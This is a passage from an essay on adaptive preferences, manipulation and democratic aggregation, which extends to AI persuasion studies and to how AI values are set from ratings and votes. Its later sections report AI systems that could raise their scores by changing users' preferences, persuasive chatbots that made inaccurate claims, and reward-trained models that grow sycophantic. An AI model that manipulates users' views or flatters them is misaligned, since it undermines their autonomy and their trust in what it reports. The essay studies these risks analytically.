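- She may have learned something. She sat in on classes in the next village and found them dull.
- She may have changed her wants on purpose, which Elster calls character planning. She saw that longing for school was making her miserable, and taught herself to take pleasure in weaving.
- She may have compromised. She still wants an education, but has agreed with her neighbours to back a new well this year and classes next year.

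Elster distinguishes learning from adaptation by whether a preference lasts after a return to the old circumstances. If a farm labourer moves to the city and comes to prefer it because he has learned what city life is like, he will still prefer it if he has to return to the farm. If he has only got used to the city, he will get used to the farm again. Elster admits that addicts' preferences may not change back either, so the test works only when addiction is an unlikely explanation.

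Character planning is harder to distinguish from sour grapes, because Anna ends up contented either way. Elster observes that people who plan their wants usually learn to value what they have, whereas people who adapt usually disparage what they lack. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that only the planner ends up with coherent preferences. If Anna calls reading pointless but pays for her granddaughter's lessons, her preferences seem inconsistent. However, *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) argues that planning does not guarantee autonomy, because a person can also compromise her autonomy by deliberately resigning herself to oppression.

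Elster says he cannot define an autonomous want. He can list processes that produce non-autonomous wants, but he is not confident that all other wants are autonomous. He offers two partial tests instead. The first is freedom to do otherwise. If Anna wants to stay at home and knows she is free to stay or go, a lack of options has not shaped her want, though something else may have. The second, which he proposes tentatively, is that a change in someone's options should not reverse their ranking of any two things. In his example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but once inside, he prefers being a guard even to being free.

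Anna cannot take the first test until the village opens the classes, and the second requires a record of what she wanted forty years ago. Elster's definition also leaves out women who never wanted schooling because the idea never occurred to them. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that he described only one kind of adaptation, in which a person rejects a wish she could not fulfil.

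### Persuasion, manipulation and a true leaflet

Anna's contentment suits the men who run the village, but that does not show that they produced it. The political theorist Steven Lukes, whom Elster quotes, called giving other people the desires you want them to have "the supreme exercise of power". Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. He thinks people adapt because they find constant frustration intolerable, not because adapting benefits their rulers. If he is right, the people who kept Anna out of school wronged her, but they did not manipulate her.

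A manipulator gets round a person's judgement instead of giving her something to judge, as a persuader does. Both may be self-interested. A shoe firm that advertises honestly wants her money, but it tells her the price and what the soles are made of, and she can see that she is reading an advertisement. The firm would be manipulating her if it lied that only two pairs were left, or secretly paid her friend to admire the shoes. A rough test is whether the method would still work if she knew exactly what the other party was doing. The friend's praise would lose its effect if she knew about the payment, but the price would still matter to her. The test is only rough because a man may know that his mother is making him feel guilty on purpose and still give in.

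In a leaflet to every household in Ruth's town, the parking company says that the congestion charge would cost a daily commuter £600 a year and that carers would have to pay too. Both claims are true, but the company leaves out the buses that the revenue would fund and the children's asthma. Tom reads the leaflet, thinks about it and votes no. Schumpeter counted the selective use of facts among the ways to manufacture a popular will. Yet Tom understood the leaflet and knew who had sent it, and it would have swayed him just as much if the company had added that it wanted him to vote no. On the rough test, the company persuaded him rather than manipulated him. A barrister also presents only one side of a case, which is fair because another barrister presents the other.

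A one-sided campaign therefore becomes a problem when voters cannot easily hear from the opponents. If the company had bought all the advertising space in town and pressed the local paper not to print the hospital's figures, Tom would have reason to complain, even though every sentence he read was true. The philosopher Jason Stanley argues in *How Propaganda Works* that open media and honest politicians matter even on the economic theory of democracy, which treats voting as the rational pursuit of self-interest. People need reliable information to vote that way.

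### Whether a government may shape preferences

Cass Sunstein would override some of the preferences people show as consumers. He also thinks that a democratic government may, and sometimes must, intervene in how preferences form, for example by countering addictions or supporting better television programmes than the market provides. He opposes what he calls subjective welfarism, the view that public action should rest only on people's private preferences. He thinks that citizens who deliberate together become more autonomous, and that people's welfare consists of more than getting what they already want.

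Much of this is compatible with counting votes as they are cast, because people who watch quiz shows every evening may still vote for a public channel that shows documentaries. A government that pays for the channel goes against their viewing habits but does what they voted for.

Votes affect other people in a way that most purchases do not, and Elster argues in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) that those people may object if a voter's preferences are defective. He concludes that a government cannot achieve justice by only adding up the preferences people bring to politics. Because the result affects other people, they have a good reason to argue with Anna, and perhaps to prevent a majority from choosing some results. They have a weaker reason to count her vote less than theirs, since their votes affect her as well.

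Sunstein claims that subjective welfarists cannot explain why a government should ever intervene in such cases. John Ferejohn replies in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* that whether they must oppose intervention depends on what they mean by "preferences". A smoker who wishes he could stop, for example, already has a preference that a tobacco tax would serve. Ferejohn adds that defending either intervention or leaving people's preferences alone requires a satisfactory theory of how each is likely to affect those preferences. The same requirement applies to the village, which has shaped women's preferences for generations by keeping them out of school.

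### Goodin's laundry

Robert Goodin's *Laundering preferences* (1995) starts from preferences that are bad in themselves. A sadist might get as much satisfaction from hurting someone as a starving man gets from a meal, and a theory that only adds up satisfaction must count the two equally. The usual response is to give people rights that protect them from others' sadistic preferences, however strong. Goodin thinks this gives up on preferences too soon. He says we should first see whether we can launder the "dirty" ones, and that we hesitate only because we know too little about what they are made of. Economists usually treat a preference as a bare ranking of outcomes and do not ask what lies behind it.

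Elster reports the objection that people who wanted power would take over any institution set up to remove spiteful or adaptive preferences, and that this would be worse than leaving the preferences alone. As Elster describes it, Goodin's answer is that people can filter their own preferences by self-censorship. A resident who would enjoy seeing a neighbour she dislikes pay the congestion charge can decide that this is no reason to vote for it. The clerk then counts her ballot like any other, so this kind of filtering is compatible with counting votes as people cast them.

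Elster thinks that public debate encourages such self-censorship. A speaker cannot easily argue for a policy by saying it is good for her, and people who keep appealing to the common good may come to care about it. But he also cites evidence that dissenters often conform just to escape the discomfort of disagreeing, which would leave their new preferences no more autonomous than Anna's.

People can only censor their own wants if they recognise them as bad. Many people can recognise their own spite, but an adaptive preference forms behind a person's back, as Elster puts it, so Anna doesn't see hers as something to censor.

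### Judging where a preference came from

If Anna will not discount her own preference, an official could do it for her, but he would need a criterion for which preferences to discount, because all preferences have causes. A woman who loves novels probably had parents who read to her before she could judge whether novels were worth reading. Nobody wants to discount her vote for a public library for that reason.

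The official would also need evidence that ballots do not contain. Elster points out that we cannot always tell whether a preference is adaptive without finding out how it arose, and he concludes that "ethics needs history". To apply this to an election, the official would have to end the secret ballot and collect 500 life stories. The official would also have a great deal of discretion, and in Ruth's town could pass the congestion charge by finding that 191 of its 595 opponents had formed their views in a bad way.

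Even an honest official who could identify adaptive preferences perfectly would have trouble discounting them fairly in the village. Suppose he finds that all 150 women who voted no have adapted to their exclusion from school. He discounts their votes, and the classes win by 220 to 130. But women, who are half the village, now cast only 100 of the 350 votes that count, or 29 per cent, and an adapted woman's vote counts only if she supports the classes. He could be more even-handed by discounting the vote of every woman the village kept out of school, however she voted, but that would leave the decision to the men, who reject the classes by 130 to 120.

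Other figures might give other results, but the test would still tend to count against the deprived. Elster notes that the fewer options people have, the more likely those options are to have shaped their wants. An official looking for adaptive preferences would therefore find most of them among people already denied a great deal. The men grew up under the same arrangement, and some may want their wives at home because of it. But they did not have to give up wanting anything, so Elster's definition does not apply to them.

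### Changing the cause or discounting the voter

The village could count Anna's vote as she cast it and change the conditions that shaped it, by opening the classes and letting her stay away. Sen and Williams give an argument for this that does not depend on guessing what she would want. They argue that something can be valuable even if nobody desires it, since a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom. The council can therefore tell Anna that women should have the chance of an education without claiming that she secretly wants one.

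The equivalent in Ruth's town is to regulate campaigners. The council could fine them for false claims, make them name their funders, and limit how much advertising space each side can buy. The philosopher Alexander Prescott-Couch suggests that a bad media environment may undermine democratic self-determination and equal relations between citizens, as well as lead to poor decisions. If he is right, the town has a reason to restrain the parking company whether or not its campaign changed the result.

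Most of the arguments for counting raw preferences allow these measures but rule out discounting voters. Respect for persons allows them because they leave each ballot as the voter cast it, but it rules out discounting Anna, whose wishes the village has already ignored once. Anti-paternalists can accept fines for lying and classes that she is free to skip, though they would object if the council made her attend or kept a true leaflet from Tom for his own good. Przeworski's argument gives the town a reason to regulate campaigns, because losers who cannot get a hearing have little hope of winning next time. But it gives no reason to discount Tom, who will resist the charge just as stubbornly whether the company persuaded or manipulated him.

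Distrust of guardians counts against both approaches, though not equally. Someone has to decide which claims are false, and a mayor could use that power to silence her opponents. Persuasion by AI systems makes false claims harder to police, since it may leave no leaflet to inspect. Still, campaign rules apply to what campaigners do, which outsiders can often check, and a court can overturn a bad ruling. Voters can also vote out a mayor who abuses the rules, as long as their ballots count in full.

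The village has a problem that the town does not. It voted against the classes, partly because of preferences that the lack of schooling produced. One solution is to treat education as one of the equal rights that no majority may refuse, like the right to vote, which Martin wanted to take from a religious minority. The clerk would then count all 280 votes against the classes, but the result would not bind the council. Another is to run the classes for a year and ask again. Elster favours such experiments, which let people learn about an alternative without committing to it.

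If the village votes to keep the classes after the trial, both votes will have favoured the arrangement people were living under at the time. Elster discusses a similar case in which the Industrial Revolution gives people new wants faster than it satisfies them, so they are more frustrated than before but would not go back. Their preferences cannot show which state is better, because they preferred the old one while they lived in it and the new one afterwards. Adding up satisfaction would favour the old one, but Elster rejects that answer because he thinks autonomy can sometimes be worth a loss of happiness. The second vote in the village does better on his test of freedom to do otherwise, because by then the women knew they could go to the classes or stay at home, even if some of them were less contented than before.

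## Preferences shaped by AI systems

The parking company in Ruth's town sent every household the same leaflet, so the children's hospital could read it and publish a reply. A chatbot could hold a different conversation with each resident, responding to whatever she said, and nobody else would see it. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change people's political opinions.

### How far a conversation moves people

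*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, recruited 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a view on one of 707 political issues, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for that view, and rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants who talked to one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved nearly 12 points further towards the view it argued for than people who had no such conversation. A month after the first of the three experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

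Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point on average. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence helped much more, producing a shift of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But the same instruction cut the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one told to give information. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found little gain from tailoring messages, but unlike Hackenburg's team it found no clear gain from conversation either.

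*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 or 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the rise remained a month later. The shift exceeded 10 points when the chatbot argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This is probably because most people had made up their minds about Trump and few had thought much about psychedelics. If so, chatbots can persuade voters more easily in referendums on unfamiliar questions than in presidential elections.

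Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people. Participants typed messages to a partner about one of ten British policy questions, without being told whether it was a person or a machine. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the questions and had about eight hours of paid research. The table gives the average shift compared with a chat about something other than politics:

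| Persuader | Shift in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent at a debater's speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false.

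Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus and professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence, but neither effect was detectable four and a half months later.

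### From experiments to elections

Suppose the hospital in Ruth's town runs a chatbot that argues for the congestion charge, which needs 96 more votes. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, though some of them might have changed their answers anyway. At that rate, the hospital would need 200 of the 595 opponents to talk to its chatbot shortly before the vote. If they talked to it the previous winter instead, and their changes of mind faded as fast as the average shift did, only about 14 of the 96 would still support the charge.

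Getting 200 opponents to talk to the chatbot would be hard. The researchers paid their participants, who typed about politics for a median of 14 minutes. Few of Ruth's neighbours would do that unpaid to hear the case against their own opinion. People may also discount a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued for the views of most economists and changed fewer minds when people thought it was politically biased. However, Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025) reports that Lin's participants still shifted their views even though they knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

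The experiments also gave each participant only one persuader, whereas the parking company could run a chatbot too. The two chatbots might cancel each other out, or the side with the faster model might win. Nobody can predict an election result from a shift measured in one private conversation, but small shifts can decide a close election. Campaigns still pay for political advertising, though Vargiu and Nai put its effect on vote choices at less than one percentage point.

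### Writing assistants

A writing assistant can influence people's views as they type, without having to draw them into an argument as a chatbot does. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published a study of this in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people took part in two experiments, writing short essays on questions such as whether to abolish the death penalty. Some of them used an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that their attitudes moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of the suggested words.

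Most participants did not notice the bias. The Transmitter reports that most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that the shift persisted even when participants were warned beforehand or given an explanation afterwards. Because the researchers deliberately biased the tool, the result shows that a biased tool can have this effect, but not whether today's tools do.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI suggestions shape what people write. The researchers interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing, and analysed 1,291 sessions with an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured one side of the debate over whether social media is good for society. The tool made a suggestion whenever a writer paused for about two seconds. Writers often read it before they had finished thinking of their own ideas, and then developed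 the suggested idea. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

Ruth might be thinking about her knees when she begins an email to the council with "I am worried about the charge because", and the tool might suggest "it will hurt small shops". The suggestion is harmless and may be true, but she now writes three paragraphs about shops and may go on worrying about them. If the tool makes the same suggestion to 300 residents, their errors will not cancel out as independent errors do. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Science News that to change the result of an election "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania".

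AI can also misrepresent opinions without changing them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions, and then to edit an AI version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which were AI versions. The AI versions made the writers seem more extreme by 4.5 points out of 100, more confident by 7.8, and more like one another. Most writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they edited the AI's text only 23 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time. In a follow-up, warnings changed neither how often writers edited the AI's text nor how often they preferred it. A council that uses residents' letters to judge how fiercely they would resist the charge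 could therefore overestimate their resistance, although this would not affect the ballots.

### When users score the system that changed them

In these experiments, researchers chose the side. A different problem arises when a system's score depends on preferences it changes. Suppose an AI system recommends one of two policies to 100 users, 40 of whom like P and 60 of whom like Q. Its score is the number of users who like the recommended policy after using the system.

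| Recommendation | Like P afterwards | Like Q afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, converting nobody | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| P, converting 30 users | 70 | 30 | 70 |

The system scores higher by recommending the policy that most users did not want at first. This can happen without anyone intending it. If engineers keep whichever version scores better, they will keep the one that changes users' preferences, and they may take its score of 70 as evidence that it serves users well.

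The result also depends on how far ahead the engineers look. Suppose that converting the 30 takes a month, and that the engineers add up the monthly scores. Recommending P gives 40 in the first month and 70 in each later month, while recommending Q always gives 60. Q leads by 120 to 110 after two months, they are level at 180 after three, and P leads by 810 to 720 after a year. The engineers could remove the reward for conversion by counting only the first two months, but this would also remove the reward for recommending anything that users need time to appreciate.

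Micah Carroll and colleagues formalized the problem of AI systems changing their users' preferences in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Engineers usually represent what a person wants with a reward function, which gives a number to each action a system might take in a situation. Carroll and colleagues make this function depend on the person's preferences at the time, and they let the system's actions change those preferences. If a user starts out liking Q and comes to like P, recommending P is worth 0 by her old preference and 1 by her new one. The mathematics doesn't determine which preference to use. They compared eight ways of choosing and found that each either encouraged influence that people would not want or made the system too cautious.

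Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, trace the difficulty to the use of preferences themselves. A ranking of P above Q looks the same whether someone reached it by thinking, by habit or under pressure. Economists have tried to exclude the bad cases, for example by discounting choices people make while addicted, but Edelman and colleagues reply that someone must first decide which cases are bad, and that this cannot be determined from the rankings. They propose that AI systems record people's values and the reasons behind them, so that a change someone would stand by can be distinguished from one caused by pressure. They concede that few such systems exist. Someone would also still have to decide which reasons count, which is the power that critics of guardians worry about.

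### Before, after or on reflection

Engineers could judge the system by what its users wanted before they used it, by what they want afterwards, or by what they would stand by if they knew how it had influenced them. Suppose that 12 of the 30 converts would still prefer P if they knew, and the other 18 would go back to Q:

| Preferences counted | Score for P | Score for Q | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
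| Before using the system | 40 | 60 | Q |
| After using the system | 70 | 60 | P |
| Those users would stand by | 52 | 60 | Q |

Counting earlier preferences removes the system's incentive to change people's minds, but it also ignores anything people have learned. If the 30 changed their minds because the system told them, truthfully, that Q would close their local clinic, the system would have to keep recommending Q to people who no longer want it. The earlier preferences could also have been shaped by others, such as the parking company through its leaflet. And people who have used AI systems since childhood have no preferences from before that influence began.

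Counting the preferences people have after an AI system has influenced them respects people as they now are, but it rewards the system for making them like whatever it is already going to provide. In the fable of the fox and the grapes, which Elster discusses, a system judged this way could score well by persuading the fox that the grapes are sour, without getting him any.

The last standard comes closest to what most people would want, since it counts changes of view that come from learning but not from trickery. It is also the hardest to apply, because the result depends on how many of the 30 would stand by their new view. If 25 would, P wins by 65 to 60, and if 20 would, the vote is tied. Engineers can either estimate the number, which means relying on counterfactual preferences and leaves Ruth unable to contest the estimate, or tell the 30 what happened and ask them.

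Asking is better, but Williams-Ceci's experiments suggest it may not be enough, because her participants kept their new attitudes after the researchers explained the bias. Perhaps the suggestions contained good arguments that people still accepted. Or perhaps an explanation cannot undo an influence that people did not notice, and they were defending opinions that now felt like their own. The rough test for manipulation is whether a method would still work if its target knew about it. The biased autocomplete passes that test in either case, so the test cannot show which explanation is right.

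The converts' judgment may also have changed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Judging faces is very different from judging policies, but if something similar happens with opinions, the 30 converts are unreliable judges of whether the system misled them.

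### Whether the problem is special to raw preferences

A raw count includes whatever preferences people have after using an AI system. A critic could say this refutes the method, because any system able to change what people want could win the count by doing so. But AI can also influence the alternatives, in some ways more than it can a raw count.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that AI could let far more people deliberate, because a language model can summarise thousands of comments and keep a discussion civil at little cost. AI does not have to change anyone's opinion to do this. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people an assistant that suggested how to phrase their messages in heated political chats. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and participants'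 policy positions did not change.

But a summary has to leave things out. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that minority views are often under-represented both in the texts that language models learn from and in the summaries they write. They cite several studies, including Santurkar and colleagues' 2023 work on whose opinions the models reflect. Suppose all 1,000 residents comment on the congestion charge, and 30 of them propose an exemption for carers. A model that gives the mini-public a page of the ten most common points may well omit the exemption, even though it might win over enough opponents to pass the charge. The members would then spend the weekend choosing between two options when the town might have accepted a third, and they could not notice the omission unless they read the comments themselves.

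AI can replace the statistician's model too. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe systems in which a language model interviews people and then predicts how each person would rate statements they have not seen. Other researchers have proposed simulating whole citizens' assemblies. Revel and Pénigaud recall Isaac Asimov's story *Franchise* (1955), in which a computer questions one chosen voter and then decides who will govern the country. They think such predictions can help people see where they agree, but warn against making them binding. Another danger is that the same system might both inform Ruth and predict her informed opinion. It could predict that she will support the charge and then persuade her to, so the prediction would come true even if she would not otherwise have supported it.

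An AI system can change a raw count only by changing what Ruth wants, and her neighbours, the newspaper and the hospital can argue with her at the same time. A summary or a simulation can change the result without changing what any resident wants. This gives the 405 some advantage over an AI's version of the 54 or the 560. That doesn't help if nearly everyone uses the same assistant and nobody knows that it leans one way.

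Defenders of raw preferences therefore need rules for AI systems as well as for counting preferences. Vargiu and Nai suggest requiring companies to say what they trained a system to do, telling people when they are talking to an AI, and limiting its use in political campaigns. When users' preferences also determine a system's score, engineers could withhold the system from a second, randomly chosen group of 100 users. If 60 of them still like Q but only 30 of the 100 people using the system do, the system has probably changed about 30 people's minds. The comparison can't show whether they were right to change. But it would stop the company from presenting the other 70 users' preferences as what they had wanted all along, and it works even if the people whose minds changed didn't notice anything.

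## Counting raw preferences to set the values of AI systems

AI companies also use people's preferences to decide how a system should behave. Suppose the council in Ruth's town buys a chatbot to answer residents' questions about the congestion charge. Someone has to decide whether it may tell Ruth how to vote, whether it should correct her belief about the private operator when she hasn't asked, and whether it will help her write an insulting letter to the mayor. Developers have used ratings of answers, votes on rules, and surveys to include people's preferences in such decisions.

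### Ratings, votes and surveys

Ratings enter through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. The standard reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

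1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, its score is about 0.41 higher. If the engineers then train the chatbot simply to score as highly as it can, it gives everybody answer A, including people who agree with the 40 per cent.

With more than two answers, the reward model also determines which voting rule is used, which was Riker's question. Suppose the nine voters who ranked three candidates for mayor had ranked three answers in the same way and compared every pair. B would win 11 comparisons, and A and C would win 8 each. When raters compare every pair equally often, the standard model gives the highest score to the answer with the most wins, so B wins, as it did under the Borda count. The model also shares the Borda count's weakness that the winner can depend on the other options, so engineers can change the winner by changing which other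 answers the raters see.

In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) note that the raters have often been crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. A comparison doesn't record why a rater preferred an answer, how strongly she preferred it, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public good. Raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but the developers merged all three into a single score.

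People can also vote on written rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on possible principles and propose new ones. They used the online platform Polis, which, as Revel and Pénigaud explain, searches for statements that appeal to people who otherwise have little in common.

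One way to find such statements is to multiply the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group has 900 members and another has 100. If 80 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second support a statement, it scores 0.72, and 81 per cent of all participants support it. If everyone in the first group and half the second support a statement, it scores 0.5, although 95 per cent of participants support it. The votes are raw preferences, but this rule gives members of the small group more influence than a simple count would.

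About half of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's. Anthropic trained one model on each list and found that the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias and was about as capable as the other. It later used one of the public's principles, on disability rights, in training Claude 3. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found no other step towards making the method participatory, and they object that this one included only US citizens.

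OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies the company had run with about 1,000 people. OpenAI then surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views on model behavior with the document. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec and that the company adopted changes where they did not. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is investing in public feedback of this kind. As in an advisory referendum, the respondents gave their views and OpenAI decided what to do about them.

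### Training a system and choosing its values

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, separate deciding which rules an AI system should follow from making it follow them. They regard RLHF and Constitutional AI as techniques for the second task, which developers can use whether experts or the public chose the rules. For example, a council could let residents vote on whether its chatbot may recommend a side, then pay raters in another country to train it accordingly. Or a committee of traffic engineers could decide, and residents could do the rating. So we can't tell who chose the values just by knowing who rated the answers.

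The distinction is sound, but a developer can skip the first problem. If it trains a chatbot on whatever answers people like, without deciding what the ratings are meant to achieve, the ratings set the values by default. Neuman (2026) observes in *Justice After Identity* that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, not necessarily with justice.

Steingrüber and Baum also explain why a developer might need the public's agreement. If everyone knew which rules were right, the developer could justify its rules by pointing out that they were the right ones. It cannot do this because reasonable people disagree, and democrats hope that giving people a say will justify the rules instead.

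### Which democratic arguments carry over

Respect for persons supports giving people a say in the rules they will live under. A paid rater abroad will never use the council's chatbot, so counting her choices shows no respect to Ruth. If residents do the rating, the argument applies in part, but Ruth would only be picking the answer she likes. Waldron wants the town to respect her view of what everyone should live under, and a vote on rules comes closer to that. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports 500 million weekly users, so the company's survey had about one respondent for every 500,000 users. A well-drawn sample of 1,000 can show fairly accurately what all users think, but it doesn't give the rest a say.

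The objection to paternalism also applies to users' own affairs. Suppose an assistant refuses to order Ruth any meat because its developer thinks she would be healthier without it. The developer is then overruling her for her own good. Steingrüber and Baum use a similar refusal to ask whether users are coerced. Any coercion would come from whoever set the rule, since the AI system is only the means. They think there is no coercion if Ruth can easily buy the meat herself or use another assistant, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody, but there might be if this assistant were the only practical way to shop. Having a range of systems with different values could therefore protect users without a vote, even if experts chose each system's values.

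A choice of systems would do less for everyone else. Steingrüber and Baum also mention a self-driving car that will not exceed a certain speed. If Ruth's neighbour can switch to a car that lets him speed past the school, the children lose the protection of the developer's rule. Choice works well for shopping, but the speed of cars needs a common rule, and anti-paternalists don't object to rules that protect other people.

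Minimalism applies poorly to AI systems, because the people who rate answers or fill in surveys cannot remove those who set the values. Users can leave, which is a kind of foot voting, and a company that fears losing them has a reason to find out what they want. It has less reason to do so when leaving is hard, much as Przeworski's winners need not please a side too weak to rebel. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe AI companies as exercising a "private, unaccountable sovereignty", and call for both regulation and public participation. Minimalism fits the council's chatbot better, since residents can vote out the councillors who chose its rules. Voters have similar power over a private developer only if the legislators they elect regulate it.

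Of the democratic arguments, distrust of guardians applies most strongly to AI systems. A developer that set values by estimating what its users would want on reflection would have to decide what reflection involves for hundreds of millions of people, and it would earn more from some answers than from others. Ruth could not correct this estimate by disagreeing with it, just as she could not correct the statistician's 560. Counting raw ratings removes the need for the estimate, but the developer still chooses the raters, the questions and the available answers.

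Steingrüber and Baum reply that experts might justify their rules without claiming to know the right ones. The experts could follow a method for acting under moral uncertainty that the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend. Suppose the council's advisers are 60 per cent confident in a view that gives letting the chatbot recommend a side 2 points, and 40 per cent confident in one that gives it −5. The expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so the chatbot should not recommend a side. If the advisers were 75 per cent confident in the first view, the value would be 0.25, and it should. This is a reasonable way to act when in doubt, but whoever supplies the percentages and points decides the result, and someone who distrusts guardians will ask what entitles the advisers to supply them.

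Steingrüber and Baum think the democratic approach has problems too. Voting rests on the assumption that people should have equal votes, for example, and some of those affected may reject this. But experts must also start from some assumption about why they should decide. A more serious worry is that people who disagree deeply will agree only on principles too vague to control anything. They might agree on "be fair", for example, and leave the developer to decide what fairness requires. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert and public input for at least some uses, with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems whose values are too similar.

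### What people ask for

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied what people say when they aren't limited to choosing between two answers. They analysed PRISM, an existing survey of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, though few came from the Global South. Participants wrote two to five sentences on how an AI system should always behave, and the researchers sorted these by the values they mentioned. Forty-nine per cent asked for truthfulness, and no other value reached 25 per cent.

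| What the system might do | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 729 | 0 | 0 |
| Behave like a human being | 131 | 22 | 76 |
| Apply guardrails to its content | 106 | 18 | 38 |
| Influence users or show bias | 12 | 5 | 265 |

The survey answers are raw preferences. Participants took a median of 13 minutes to answer about 20 questions, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as whatever was at the top of people's minds. Someone who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who sorted the same answers by value agreed only moderately, so the smaller differences between values mean little.

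The 729 respondents also wanted different things. Some asked for sources or the consensus of experts, some for every side of a question, and some for unpopular claims they thought political correctness was hiding. They often attached conditions, such as that the system should never sound human unless asked to. A referendum on whether AI systems should be truthful would pass easily, but developers would still not know how a system should answer a question on which experts and popular opinion disagree.

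The disagreement about human-like behaviour is easier to deal with. A single reward model may give everyone the friendly manner that most people like, although 76 respondents objected to it. But Ruth's neighbour suffers little harm if her chatbot is chatty and his is not, so each could choose. Disagreements about guardrails are harder to deal with. One respondent complained that a model had refused to help them practise coming out to a transphobic parent, and a setting might solve that. Another did not want AI systems to help terrorists, and nobody would leave that to each user's preference.

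### Approval and accuracy

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* against aligning AI systems with aggregated human preferences, partly because people say they want accurate answers but give higher ratings to answers that feel right given what they already believe. A rater who shares Ruth's mistake about the private operator may mark down a chatbot that corrects it. On subjects they know little about, raters also judge by fluency, confidence and length. Training on their approval therefore encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they already think or like to hear. Kazeev and Phan cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2024) showing that models trained this way learn to agree with users who need correcting.

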